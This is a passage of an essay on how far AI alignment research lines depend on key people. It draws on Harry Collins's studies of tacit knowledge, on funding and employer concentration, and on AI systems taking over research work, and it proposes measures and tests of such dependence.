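The line survived about two years without Christiano as a full-time member, which rules out the most pessimistic forecast. We can't measure how much the line depended on him, because there is no comparison line and progress might have been even faster with him there full-time. The separation was also incomplete. A post from the Alignment Research Center, published after Neyman's update, lists Christiano among the people who did the work it describes, though it is unclear how much of his contribution came before he returned.

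ARC has since opened some of the work to outsiders. It is running a public contest to improve its estimation methods for simple networks, and Winer thinks academics could extend the methods to other kinds of systems. If contestants who have never spoken to anyone at ARC beat its algorithms, that part of the research line could probably survive losing the whole team. But Winer writes that extending the methods to real-world data currently takes too much background for outsiders to attempt.

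## What the records leave out

ARC's papers contain only part of the background that outsiders would need to extend its work. The rest is in drafts, conversations and the researchers' experience, and author lists, citations and commits record very little of that.

### Work that stays private

Some alignment researchers see no need to publish because the readers they care about are already colleagues. According to Transformer, David Krueger listed in 2023 the reasons that researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues. The first was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Not publishing saves a small group time as long as the group stays together.

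Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A company researcher's list of papers may therefore omit finished work and lean towards subjects that reviewers were likely to approve.

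Even someone with inside access may be unable to report what they found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. A study of which employees a company's research depends on would probably run into the same problem.

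### Know-how that nobody writes down

Some knowledge is missing from private documents too. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how a gas laser called the TEA laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that announced it in 1970 to seven laboratories in Britain. Nobody had built one without experienced help, and several attempts from written sources alone had failed. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had taken in someone who knew how to build it. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

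Collins later described one cause of failure in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today). People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long, and the laser didn't work. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of the lead mattered.

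Better notes would have helped only up to a point, because the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossible. Another British group made the shape roughly with templates and a file, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

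Most alignment experiments are software, which is easier to copy than a laser. A code repository can include every setting, and several outside teams reproduced emergent misalignment within months. The laser is probably a better comparison for large training runs, where people rely on experience to tell a harmless irregularity from a sign that the run is about to fail. Collins thought that theory also involves unwritten knowledge, since learning to use a symbol properly takes practice as well as rules. But he studied experimenters because he knew of no way to observe this in theorists. Unwritten knowledge could matter a great deal for a theoretical agenda like Kosoy's, but there is almost no evidence either way.

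The person with the crucial skill may also be a minor coauthor. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, examined Russian measurements of how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating. Part of the skill was finding a support that absorbed none of the crystal's energy. Western groups failed to repeat the measurements for about twenty years, partly because they lacked such know-how. Suppose R is the only member of the ten-paper line who can do a step like that. R is on one paper and has 5% of the credit, so every measure ranks R far below L. But if all the planned experiments need that step, they would stop when R left.

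### Influence without authorship

Many prominent alignment researchers say the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped them decide to join the field, according to Transformer. These writings include a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, which no index of alignment papers would contain. Yudkowsky would have a presence share of zero in most of the lines these readers went on to start.

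The evidence for this influence is people's own accounts of their motives, and some of them might have found the field anyway. The influence has also already happened, and the fan fiction would go on attracting readers if Yudkowsky stopped working, so it doesn't make the field's future work depend on him. A lead who has to persuade a donor every year is much harder to do without.

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment funding follows particular people. Grant applications would be a place to start, because they name an applicant. If L signed every application that paid for the ten-paper line, L's departure could cut off its funding even if P and Q could do all the research. A funder can check for this kind of dependence without an indicator by asking its own staff whether they would have approved the last grant if P had applied instead of L.

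### People who leave together

Suppose a line has ten authors, each with a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten leave in the same year is one in ten billion. But if they all work in one team that has a 5% chance of being closed that year, the chance is about 5%, even though the line would look very safe from its author count. The six key developers of the Point Cloud Library may have similarly depended on a single source of funding.

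In 2026, for example, one decision to reorganise OpenAI affected many safety researchers. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

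Publication records couldn't settle that dispute, because papers lag behind such changes. A merger also doesn't have to end any line of research. The same people may carry on under a new manager, or their projects may now have to compete with product work for time and computing power.

We can detect this kind of risk by running the usual calculations on employers and funders instead of people. Suppose L, P and Q work at one nonprofit, R works at a university, and S and T work at another university. One foundation funds the nonprofit and R's post, and a second funder pays S and T. The bus factors below assume that any coauthor can continue a paper's work.

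| Unit | Largest presence share | Largest share of credit | Effective number | Bus factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 48% | 3.2 | 3 |
| Employers | 90% | 85% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Funders | 90% | 90% | 1.2 | 1 |

The line could lose any two people without serious trouble, but not the nonprofit or the foundation. The same method can measure dependence on access to a company's unreleased models, if someone records which models each paper used. An author's employer is a poor substitute for that record. Transformer found that access varies within companies and that some employees reported having little more than academics do.

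These calculations assume that the work ends when the organisation does, which is too pessimistic if people can continue it elsewhere. METR, for example, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and is now a separate nonprofit. A team that leaves together may continue its research better than one person who leaves alone, provided the work doesn't need the old employer's models or private code.

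### When AI systems do the research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The company released the figure with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and based it on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such estimates and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate AI-produced work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

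The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research, and the share could be higher for safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research but 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI. Computing power is only a rough guide, because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

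When an AI system did much of the work, authorship is weaker evidence of who understands a result, just as a commit is weaker evidence of who understands the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 programming sessions, found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. If research is similar, a paper's human authors probably know why they chose the question but may not know how to get the experiment running again. An author list would then be better evidence of who understands the research direction than of who has the practical knowledge. This is an inference from who made the decisions, and a direct test would have to examine what the authors can explain.

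AI may also make it easier to resume a line that has lost its lead. One benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A successor can therefore get help with old code if it was released, though rerunning code requires less understanding than any other form of replication.

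The evidence that AI can supply direction is weaker. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In those sessions, a researcher had already chosen the project and brought it to that point, and there may be nobody to do that after a lead leaves.

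Even if AI makes every line easier to resume, dependence may not fall, because AI also helps leads who stay. In the earlier example, the ten-paper line would produce 12 papers if L stayed and 6 if L left.

| Effect of AI | Papers if L stays | Papers if L leaves | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Helps both equally | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Mostly helps the successors | 15 | 12 | 20% |
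| Mostly helps L | 24 | 9 | 63% |

The programming study weakly supports the last row. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A lead usually knows the subject best, so AI could widen the gap between the lead and everyone else. But the gap would narrow if successors could use AI to learn the subject quickly.

### Asking the people involved

Interviews can find people who are missing from the records. Collins located his seven British laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser, then checked how many he would have found by other methods.

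| Method | Laboratories found |
|---|---|
| Asking each laboratory for names | 7 |
| Applications to the Science Research Council | 4 |
| Questionnaire to every physics department | 3 |
| Papers citing the original articles | 1 |

The citation search did badly partly because he ran it only about eighteen months after the laser became public, when few groups had published anything. Many alignment lines are just as young. His own method relied on one well-connected government laboratory that knew all the others. More than half of the possible pairs among the other six laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser, so without the government laboratory he might have missed some of the six.

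For a research line, it makes sense to question people separately about particular tasks. An interviewer could ask L, P, Q and R who could design the next experiment, who could run it, and who could convince the funder to pay for it. If all four named L to design it and P to run it, the line would have two key people, and presence share would have identified only one of them. If only P said that P could replace L, the interviewer would have reason to look further.

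People's honest answers can still be wrong. A theoretical physicist quoted by Collins said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. People also can't list knowledge that they don't know they have. No interviewer would have learned about the capacitor's lead by asking the laser's builders for their most important tips.

People may also hold back. Some scientists in the laser study answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and they admitted this to Collins only when he pressed them on technical details. Staff at one laboratory let him see equipment they had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. A funder is less likely to get candid answers than Collins was, because a team that wants its grant renewed has an incentive to say it could manage without its lead, while a lead negotiating a salary has an incentive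 to seem irreplaceable. An interviewer who knows the subject but has no say over the money would probably get better answers.

Comparing what people say with what they do also helps. To study how AI was changing its employees' work, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth, and examined internal data on their use of Claude Code. Similarly, if P and Q said they rarely needed L, an interviewer studying key-person dependence could check how many questions they had sent L in the past month.

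### Letting a newcomer continue the work

A more demanding test is to have a newcomer continue the work while the lead is away. Using the papers, code and notes, the newcomer would try to run the next planned experiment within a fixed time, writing down every question they wanted to ask the lead without sending any. Afterwards, the lead would answer the questions and judge the result. Questions that the lead can answer only by demonstrating something at the computer are better evidence of dependence than questions that a page of notes could have answered, because missing notes are easy to add.

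There appears to be no published test of this kind in alignment. Such a test could also measure what AI contributes if two newcomers with similar experience attempted the same experiment and only one had an AI agent.

The result would depend heavily on who the newcomer was. A strong researcher might succeed even in a fragile line, while a weak one might fail in a line that many others could continue. A few trials would also leave the true success rate very uncertain. If newcomers succeeded in all three of three experiments, a standard 95% confidence interval would still extend down to 29%.

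The bigger limitation is that a short absence mostly tests whether people can carry out existing plans. A lead who goes away for a month usually leaves instructions, and the group may not need a new idea until long after the lead returns. To test whether people can also set direction, the newcomer could propose the next three experiments before seeing the lead's own list. Specialists could then rate both sets without knowing who wrote them. This would take several people weeks, so it is practical only for well-funded lines.

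### Adding names

If funders rewarded low dependence, leads could improve their scores without changing anything about the work. For example, L could add two colleagues, U and V, as coauthors on all eight of L's papers, although neither worked on any of them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| L's presence share | 80% | 80% |
| L's share of credit | 48% | 21% |
| Effective number of authors | 3.2 | 5.9 |
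| Bus factor, if any coauthor can carry on | 3 | 5 |

Only presence share is unaffected, and L could lower that by leaving L's name off some papers. Counts of independent work are harder to inflate with extra names because they exclude anyone who has published with L. However, L could supervise students without publishing with them, and the students' work would then look independent.

There is no sign that alignment researchers do this, and they have little reason to while funders ignore these measures. Courtesy authorship is already common in science, though, so a funder who set a minimum bus factor should expect author lists to grow. Interviews and handover tests are harder to manipulate, because U and V would have to explain or continue the papers that list them as authors. A funder could also use the indicators only to choose which lines to examine more closely, so that leads would gain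 less from a better score.

### Why a new line depends on someone

Every new idea starts with one person or a small group, so low dependence is not a merit in itself. The Canadian inventors of the laser that Collins studied built it despite written and verbal assurances that the principle couldn't work. A journal rejected their first article because a referee found it not particularly interesting. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind them on a more complex version, but the simple design that worked first had apparently not occurred to either. In 1968 the whole line depended on one laboratory, and a funder who required several independent teams would have turned it down.

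Popular research lines can also draw people away from better ideas. Duede and Evans describe how the early successes of symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. Symbolic AI would have scored well on almost any measure of how many people could continue the work, but its methods failed to scale, and neural networks succeeded once computers were fast enough.

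Fragile one-person lines are a better investment when a single researcher can get far alone, as in some theoretical work, than when progress takes a large team. Suppose a funder can pay 20 researchers and each new idea has a 5% chance of being right. If they form two teams of ten, each with its own idea, the chance of backing at least one right idea is about 10%. If all 20 work alone on separate ideas, and each has a 10% chance of leaving before finishing, the chance that at least one right idea is completed is 60%. But this assumes that one person can take an idea as far as ten people can. If a lone researcher who stays is only a tenth as likely as a team to make a right idea work, the chance falls to about 9%, slightly worse than with two teams.

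Making a line less dependent on its lead also takes up the lead's time. After the Canadian laboratory announced its laser, visitors came from all over the world, and one of the inventors received so many requests for lectures and conference appearances that he travelled 86,000 miles in a year. He told Collins that development of the laser stopped for that whole year.
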